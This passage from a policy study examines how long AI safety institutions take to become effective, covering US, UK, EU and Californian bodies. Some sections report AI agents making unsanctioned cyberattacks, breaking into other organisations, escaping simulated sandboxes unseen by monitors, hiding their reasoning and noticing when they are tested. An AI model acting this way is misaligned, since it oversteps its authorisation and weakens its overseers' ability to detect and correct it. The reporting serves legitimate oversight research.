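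The institute has since lost three directors. The first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week. The Washington Post's sources said that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over and then resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

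By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its AI safety reports no longer appeared. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

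Outsiders can easily confirm that the director and the reports are missing. The claim about the new reporting line comes from two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the change, if real, could let officials alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. More money would help, since the centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

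That $10 million is also the amount the institute had for 2024/25, so its approved budget did not change over a period in which it lost its leaders and stopped publishing. The choice of indicator therefore affects both when an institution appears to start and whether a decline is visible.

The lead-time argument assumes that an institution finished before T will still work when T arrives. The American case suggests a second condition:

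P(ready at T) = P(built by T) × P(still capable at T, given that it was built by T)

In an invented example where an institution has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its capability for good, one finished five years before it is needed has a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of still working at T. Finishing early is still better than finishing late, because an institution that does not exist at T cannot help. But a government that builds early has to keep paying, hiring and protecting the institution's independence, and estimates of L leave out this work. An institution can also recover, and rebuilding a centre that still has a budget and some experienced staff may be quicker than starting again.

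### Executive Order 14409 and the work of testing

While the centre was losing its leaders, the administration gave some model testing to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works. A small group of national-security officials develops the tests and sets a secret threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government communications, decides which models reach the threshold. The government then asks developers that volunteer to take part for up to 30 days' access to those models before the models go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

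A White House official said the testing framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The work took only two months because the agencies already had secure buildings, cleared staff and budgets. The Commission likewise assembled the AI Office from existing parts. But a finished framework shows only that officials have agreed how to test a model. Because the process is classified, outsiders may not learn when the first test takes place or what it finds.

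The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work for the same agencies, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It accepts that this would add time and cost.

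Testing for cyberattack capabilities probably continued while the institution shrank, and the NSA may well be better at it than a small civilian centre ever was. There is less reason to be confident that testing for other dangers continued. The order's testing framework covers cyber capabilities but not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISSI may still be testing for that. The companies planning SAFA considered leaving their testing to CAISSI, which suggests they thought it was capable of doing it.

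Publication is the clearest loss. A classified test can inform the president, but not a hospital choosing a model or a foreign regulator without its own testers. If an AI safety institute is meant only to inform the government, the United States may have moved part of the institution without losing it. But if the institute is also meant to inform everyone else, it was less operational in November 2026 than two years earlier.

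Other parts of the government acted on AI without giving the centre a leading role. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the directive by the end of the month. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of security flaws. Сизов notes that the centre was not among the agencies the White House named. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later, according to ABC News, his administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

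## First guidance and first model evaluation

An institution that has staff and money still has to produce something. A regulator's first output is usually guidance for the companies it supervises, and a testing body's is usually an evaluation of a model. Some institutions do both, in either order. The EU had a code for the developers of large models a year before it could compel them to hand over models for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models for more than two years when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan to help the industry agree on good practice.

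### Drafts, final guidance and signed codes

Guidance comes in several forms, and a company can rely on some more than others. A draft helps a company prepare, but the regulator may still change it. Final guidance shows how officials interpret the law, although a court may interpret it differently. Companies that sign a code of practice publicly commit to particular measures. A technical standard is the most exact form, since a company or product can be tested against it.

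The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models went through most of these stages in a year. The AI Office invited participants the same week the AI Act entered into force. Thirteen independent experts then wrote the text with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The second draft was 66 pages long, up from 36, and had a different structure, so a company that built its plans on the first would have had to revise them within five weeks. A first draft is therefore a poor endpoint, even though it is the first document a company can read.

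The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late. The duties it explains applied from 2 August, so companies had 23 days to study the final version instead of three months. Lawmakers were able to keep that date because fines were still a year away and a company could comply without using the Code.

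The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. A signature shows what a company has promised, but the Commission still has to judge in each case whether the company complies with the law. The Code also affects companies that refuse to sign, since they must satisfy the Commission by other means and can expect more requests for information.

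The Code still needed interpretation after it was finished. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret just one of the Code's commitments. That commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing the gravest risks, and it divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies needed more clarity about this division, so the report adds a legal analysis and a checklist. A company could therefore have signed the Code in July 2025 and still been unsure fifteen months later what it had agreed to. This may be partly because the Code was written quickly, and general wording is easier to agree on than a checklist.

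### The late standards for high-risk systems

For high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, the AI Act relies on *harmonised standards*, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Codes of practice give companies less protection than this.

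A finished standard has this effect only once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies first publish the standard, and the Commission then checks it against the Act before the reference can appear. The milestone is best dated to the reference, because companies cannot rely on the presumption before then.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so the two bodies began work while the law's wording was still changing. Their first deadline was April 2025. When it became clear that they would miss it, the Commission moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. At the time, the high-risk duties were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to use the standards even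 if the bodies had met the new deadline.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the last quarter of 2026. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the task's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus on one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee could not simply adapt older work.

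On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was about three years and five months after the original request, whereas the Code of Practice took less than a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the standards bodies had to write something precise enough to carry legal weight. Still, the lead time for "first guidance" under the same law can range from less than a year to more than three.

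A single standard also doesn't cover every requirement. A quality management standard can help a company show that it has proper procedures, but not that its recruitment software is accurate. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several of the standards. If they arrive then, companies will have less than eight months before the first postponed high-risk duties apply in December 2027, and the Commission's review will take up some of that time.

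The late standards helped to delay those duties, but the late Code delayed none, which suggests that lateness matters most when companies have no other practical way to show that they comply. Under laws of this kind, the regulator's lead time includes the time the standards committee needs. Companies also help to write the standards, so a company that wants its duties to start later benefits if the writing goes slowly, although the known causes of this delay are more ordinary.

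The Commission could reduce this dependence by writing its own guidance, and it has been drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are not ready. But it also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, postponing them for a second time, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*.

### The steps of a model evaluation

Outside evaluators need access to the model, and before its release they depend on the developer's cooperation to get it. They learn more if the developer switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they can then see what the model can do without them. They also need time, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less of it before each release.

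The testers then have to design the tests. AISI wrote in November 2024 that no single test was enough, and described three methods it combined. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick idea of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, researchers measure whether people such as novices or computer science students get better at a potentially harmful task with AI's help. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know, but they need human participants, so they are harder to repeat for every new model.

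Running the tests has become dangerous in itself. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the institute wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise. The testers switched off its cyber filters and used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so that nothing it did could reach a real computer. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.)

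Much of the reporting that follows an evaluation is private. AISI says that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and that its tests are not "government safety certificates". A public result can also have two dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, is dated 3 September and has sections on the institute's tests. The institute published its separate account of the simulated attacks on 28 September.

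The last step is a change by the developer, such as a stronger safeguard or a delayed release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. To establish when the first such change happened, somebody would need to know which fault the testers found, what the company changed, and whether it made the change before release. The company usually controls that information. It may also have planned the fix anyway, in which case the evaluation did not cause it.

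"First evaluation" can mean any of four events. A test of a released model shows that an institution has competent testers. A *pre-deployment evaluation*, meaning an outside test before release, shows that it can also get access in time to be useful. A published result lets outsiders check some of the work. Only a result that changes a release shows an effect on the danger, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. The amount an institution publishes is not a reliable measure of its effect.

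### Dating the British institute

Britain's institute shows how far apart these events can be, even for a body that moved quickly and needed no new law.

| Date | Event | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | The government announces a taskforce | An intention to act |
| June 2023 | The taskforce's chair takes up the post | Leadership, but almost no technical staff |
| November 2023 | The government launches the institute | A name and a public mission |
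| By 5 February 2024 | The institute says it has begun pre-deployment testing | Access to unreleased models |
| May 2024 | The institute publishes its first results | Completed tests of released models |
| November 2024 | Joint pre-deployment test with the American institute | An ability to work with another government's testers |

When the chair arrived in June 2023, the government department responsible had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, which also said the institute had been "in operation for nearly a year". The government had launched the institute only six months earlier, so the chair was counting from June 2023 and treating the taskforce and the institute as one organisation. In November 2024 the institute celebrated its first anniversary, this time counting from the launch.

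June 2023 is a reasonable date for the start of operations, because the taskforce's people and work carried over into the institute. November 2023 is a reasonable date for the start of the institute under that name, but using it to calculate lead time is misleading. It makes the first pre-deployment tests seem to have taken about three months at most, which would be remarkably fast. Counting from April 2023 gives up to ten months, which better reflects how long a government with almost no testers needed to acquire testing staff.

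The order of the published results also gives the false impression that the institute started with released models and moved on to unreleased ones later. The first results, published in May 2024, described tests that the institute had run the month before on publicly available models. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models. But the institute had already tested at least one unreleased model. On 5 February 2024 it reported that its pre-deployment testing was under way, and the Chancellor mentioned one such test in that year's Budget.

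If ministers mainly need to learn about new models before the public gets them, the pre-deployment tests of early 2024 are the better endpoint. These tests are less well documented, because the institute announced that they had begun but did not release the results. The May results are easier to check but less relevant to preventing harm, since anyone could already use the models tested.

November 2024 is a safe date for joint pre-deployment testing by AISI and its US counterpart, but their cooperation began earlier. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and in November AISI wrote that they had conducted several joint exercises since then.

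### Whether the ability lasts

A first evaluation shows only that an institution could test one model at one time. The American centre declined after the joint test, and even a healthy institution can lose some of its ability. In August 2026 AISI, which had been testing models for more than two years, reported that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task during one of its cyber evaluations and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, so for several weeks it could not run some of its most important tests. AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and it resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

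The models also change. An institution that could evaluate the chatbots of 2024 may be unable to evaluate the agents of 2026, even if it has kept all its staff. In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) and an accompanying paper, which give evidence that one part of the task is getting harder. The evidence concerns *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on the institute's pre-deployment tests and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

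Written reasoning is useful to testers because it can reveal why a model did something. The institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only those that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

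In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor could see only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result is therefore more a warning about a trend than an estimate of how often a released model would escape.

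The finding most relevant to evaluations is that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. 凤凰网 reports that models did sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether somebody was monitoring them, though the 96 per cent figure measures only how often Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility. If such changes become common, a good test result will be weaker evidence of safety than the same result was in 2024. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident as parts of the same problem, and a model that hides its reasoning makes all three harder.

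Defenders of testing bodies can reply that nobody should judge such a body by its first evaluation. Repeated tests of new models are better evidence, because each one requires the institution to get access again and keep its methods up to date. AISI does well by this measure. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and had studied more than 30 after about two years, so it seems to have kept a fairly steady pace. In its simulated attacks on GPT-6 Astra, AISI compared the model with two predecessors, which a body that had tested only one model could not have done. Even the bad news about monitoring is partly evidence of competence, since only an institution that had tested several generations of models could have detected the trend.

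This reply is mostly right, but a count of tests can hide a decline in their quality. An institution could run the same questions on thirty models and learn less each time as the models outgrow them. It may also keep getting access only because its findings have not yet caused a developer much trouble, and the count doesn't show how a developer would respond if a finding threatened an important release. A stricter endpoint would be the date by which an institution had tested several successive models before release, updating its methods for each. For Britain that date is later than February 2024, when pre-deployment testing had only begun. November 2024 is a plausible estimate, because the institute had by then evaluated 16 models and worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though some of the 16 were already public. By that estimate, Britain took about a year and a half after announcing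 the taskforce to build a reliable testing body, nearly twice as long as it took to begin testing unreleased models.

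## First enforcement

A testing institute can find a fault in a model, but usually only a body with legal powers can make the developer fix it. First enforcement, the last of the seven milestones, is the first use of such a power against a particular company. A case normally goes through several steps, and journalists and officials call almost all of them "enforcement".

| Step | What it shows | The AI Office by 6 December 2026 |
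| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal dialogue | The company is willing to talk | Under way since 2025 |
| Formal request for information | The regulator has used a legal power, without accusing anyone | First sent in August 2026 |
| Opened investigation | The regulator suspects a breach | None announced, but possible in December or January |
| Preliminary finding | The regulator has a case for the company to answer | None announced |
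| Order | The company must change something | None announced |
| Fine | The regulator has concluded that the company broke the law | None announced |
| Judgment on appeal | A court has examined the decision | None |
| Changed conduct | The company behaves differently | Unclear |

Informal dialogue doesn't meet the definition, because the regulator isn't using a legal power. A formal request for information barely meets it. Changed conduct comes last in the table but can happen at any point. A company may alter a product within a week of first hearing from a regulator, or it may pay a fine and carry on as before. Changed conduct matters most for the lead-time argument, because a fine protects people only if it changes someone's behavior. It is also the hardest step to assign a date to, so most estimates will have to use one of the formal steps instead.

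### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act sets out the AI Office's main powers over developers of general-purpose models in four articles. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for the source code.

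Article 93 lets the office require changes, from better safeguards to the recall of a model. According to Lawfare, the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A case can therefore end without a fine or a formal finding that the company broke the law, so the first enforcement may come before the first fine.

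Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Lawfare puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A company can be fined for breaching its duties, and also for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

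Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignored requests and refused access. This seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these offences. The lower figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

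### The first formal requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Virkkunen's account puts the first use between Monday 24 August and Wednesday 26 August, which fits Mätzler's date, so the 29 August date given in some reports is too late.

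The Commission's questions about safety and security covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires and some that had not answered informal questions.

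Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. In September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A formal request may therefore indicate that informal contact had failed or never started, and counting formal requests would understate the office's supervision of the companies it talked to most.

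The August letters were also about as mild as a formal step can be. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission has sent another. EU competition law similarly distinguishes between simple and binding requests. The letters still show that the office could identify the companies it supervises, write questions for them and use a legal power within about three weeks of gaining it.

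### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks that both companies had disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations. The inquiry began informally. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew of them, according to Foo (2026), and at the end of July officials were still deciding whether they needed to follow up.

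The companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the Commission's demand for information on 9 October, the day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

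According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The inquiry is therefore formal only in the sense that the Commission has used a legal power and can fine a company that gives misleading answers. It has not opened proceedings or accused either company of a breach. Euronews was right to call this an investigation in the everyday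 sense, but it would be a mistake to record October 2026 as the date the AI Office opened its first investigation.

The inquiry tests the AI Act as well as the office that enforces it. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for testing before release excludes both incidents, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, but she is the commissioner responsible for them and could hardly say otherwise during the inquiry.

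A company could also object that both incidents became public before the Commission gained its power to fine. An order might be easier to defend than a fine, since it concerns what the developer does next rather than what it did in July. But if a court accepted the lawyers' reading of the exemption, the EU's AI Office could be well run and still have no authority over one of the dangers people most want it to control. Few estimates of the office's lead time include the time needed to amend the Act and close that gap.

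### The Digital Services Act

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, because the Commission directly enforces the Act's rules for the largest online platforms. Those rules began to apply in August 2023. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a formal request for information that October, opened proceedings in December, and published preliminary findings in July 2024. The first fine under the Act came on 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's paid blue tick misled people about whose identity the company had verified.

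The Commission opened an investigation less than four months after the duties began and imposed a fine about two years and three months after they began. The case against X took up almost all of the time in between. If the AI Office opened proceedings in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would impose its first fine around the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because it is based on one case. The AI Office could be slower because it has fewer people and harder technical questions, or faster because it supervises far fewer companies at the frontier and has been talking to them since 2025.

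Lawfare argues that the Commission's early proceedings were effective before it issued any fine, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. The article doesn't measure this effect, but there is at least one clear example. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards programme within days, and in August the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme.

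The Digital Services Act had therefore changed a product more than a year and a half before it led to a fine. A government that measured only the time to the first fine would overestimate how long the law took to have any effect. However, this example may make the law look more effective than it is, because the rewards programme was new and ran in only two countries, so TikTok gave up little by dropping it. A developer that had spent billions on a model would have much more reason to resist.

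### Italy's fine on OpenAI

A court may overturn a fine on appeal. In March 2023, long before the AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

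The Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, after investigating how the company had collected and used personal data. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. A list of AI enforcement compiled in January 2025 would have included this as a completed case, with about 21 months from the first order to the fine, but anyone compiling the list now has to decide whether an annulled fine still counts.

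The annulled decision should count for some purposes. The Garante showed that it could investigate a leading AI company and reach a decision, but not that the decision would survive an appeal, and a company that expects to win on appeal has less reason to change its behaviour. The annulment also doesn't undo what the 2023 order achieved. That order took weeks rather than years, and because of it OpenAI lost access to a large market for a time and made visible changes to the product. If the test is changed conduct, April 2023 is a better date for the first enforcement than December 2024.

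The EU's fines on model developers would also be open to appeal, and a final judgment can come years after the fine. An endpoint set at the first judgment would measure whether a penalty is legally secure. But it would make the regulator seem slower to change what companies do than it is, since a company may comply while its appeal is pending.

### California's attorney general

A government can also enforce an AI law without creating a regulator. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum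 penalty is $1 million per violation.

California could enforce SB 53 about three months after it was signed because the attorney general's office already had lawyers, a budget and the authority to go to court. The EU took two years after entry into force to reach the same point for general-purpose models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because SB 53 requires much less. The attorney general cannot recall a model under it, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for these rules. An existing office also has other work and may have nobody who can tell whether a developer's account of its safety tests is accurate.

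The date from which the state could enforce SB 53 is clear, but the first enforcement may have no public date. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A lawsuit would have an exact public date, but an investigation that ended in a private warning might never become public.

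### What the absence of penalties shows

If a regulator has imposed no penalties, it may be doing nothing, it may be settling problems privately, or the companies may be obeying the law. The same uncertainty applies to New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

The longer the AI Office goes without imposing a fine, the stronger the evidence that it is passive. Suppose at least one developer has committed a serious breach, and an observer thinks the office is equally likely to be active or passive. The case against X suggests that even an active regulator would rarely impose a fine within four months. If an active regulator had a 98 per cent chance of imposing no fine in that time, and a passive one a 100 per cent chance, four months without a fine would raise the probability that the office is passive from 50 per cent to only 50.5 per cent. If an active regulator had just a 20 per cent chance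 of imposing no fine in four years, four years without one would raise that probability to 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the lack of a fine by December 2026 is almost no evidence of inaction.

There is better evidence about compliance, and it is mixed. In March 2026, before the Commission's powers began, an official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Five months later, Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none. So compliance with at least one duty was not good in the quiet year before August 2026. Outsiders could establish this because the summaries are public, but they cannot check in the same way whether a company has secured a model against theft.

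For the less visible duties, the strongest evidence of compliance would come from outside the companies. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others make this point in an open letter to EU leaders, Uuk reports. They note that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. If independent tests repeatedly matched the developers' reports, an absence of fines would be much stronger evidence of compliance. The EU's cybersecurity agency has started testing, and by September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen, but access alone does not show whether the companies meet all their duties.

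Private settlement would leave different evidence. A company would change a safeguard or publish a missing document soon after the regulator contacted it, and ideally the regulator would later publish the dates of the contact and the change. Binding commitments under Article 93 would be even clearer evidence. Without such records, a regulator can take credit for a change the company had already planned, and a company that ignored a warning can describe the exchange as constructive.

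An outsider would need to know what the office received and what it did next to detect inaction. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. The office keeps submissions confidential, but it could still publish the number of credible complaints, how many led to a formal request and how long each took. If many serious complaints had no follow-up, neither compliance nor settlement would easily explain it.

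The dates of incident reports would help too. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it received the report, as Cornelißen notes. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI complied or the Commission overlooked a late report. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated incident information each year from 2027, which outsiders should be able to compare with the number of public cases.

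A regulator may also hold back for political reasons. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the developers the AI Office watches most closely are American. If the office sent requests to both European and American companies but opened proceedings only against the European ones, fear of retaliation would be a plausible explanation. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would make that explanation less likely.

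Supporters of early penalties think that the office cannot wait for several years of evidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period runs to the start of February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would fall within it. A Commission official preferred to speak of a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The TikTok and X cases suggest that the office could do both by opening a case early and letting the company offer binding commitments. They also suggest that the office could realistically open its first investigation within Touzet's period, but not impose its first fine by then.

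## How state-capacity research measures whether institutions work

A regulator could pass all seven milestones without changing what any AI company does. Each milestone marks a single event, but the lead-time argument depends on *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Researchers have tried to measure state capacity for decades, mostly by studying long-established parts of government such as tax offices, schools and courts. Their methods, and the objections to them, also apply to AI regulators.

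### Fukuyama's four measures

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. He considered four ways of measuring this ability and found problems with all of them.

Procedural measures assess how a bureaucracy runs itself. Max Weber's list includes hiring for technical qualifications, a clear hierarchy and a defined area of responsibility for each office. Fukuyama would still want to know whether officials get their jobs on merit or through political connections. But Weber's list omits enforcement power, so an agency could satisfy it and still be very ineffective. Some of the conditions may even do harm. Weber expected officials to make a career of government, and Fukuyama doubts that American agencies would improve if talented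 people from companies and universities could no longer join them for a few years. An AI testing body would probably suffer more than most from such a restriction, because it needs people with recent experience of advanced models.

Capacity measures assess a government's resources. The most common is tax revenue, because collecting taxes takes skill and the money pays for other government work. But revenue also depends on how much a government wants to collect. The United States showed in both world wars that it could raise far more than it does in peacetime. Governments can also waste the money, or get it from natural resources instead of taxes. Fukuyama therefore wants to measure the education and professionalism of officials as well. He attributes part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s to more professional staff.

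Fukuyama uses "output" to mean final results such as literacy and health. He rejects these as measures of government, mainly because so much else affects them. The Coleman Report, an American study from the 1960s, found that pupils' friends and families affected their results much more than what the public sector put into schools. Services are also hard to measure, and a school judged by test scores may teach to the test. Good results can also come from bad methods, as when a police state reduces street crime through mass arrests and torture.

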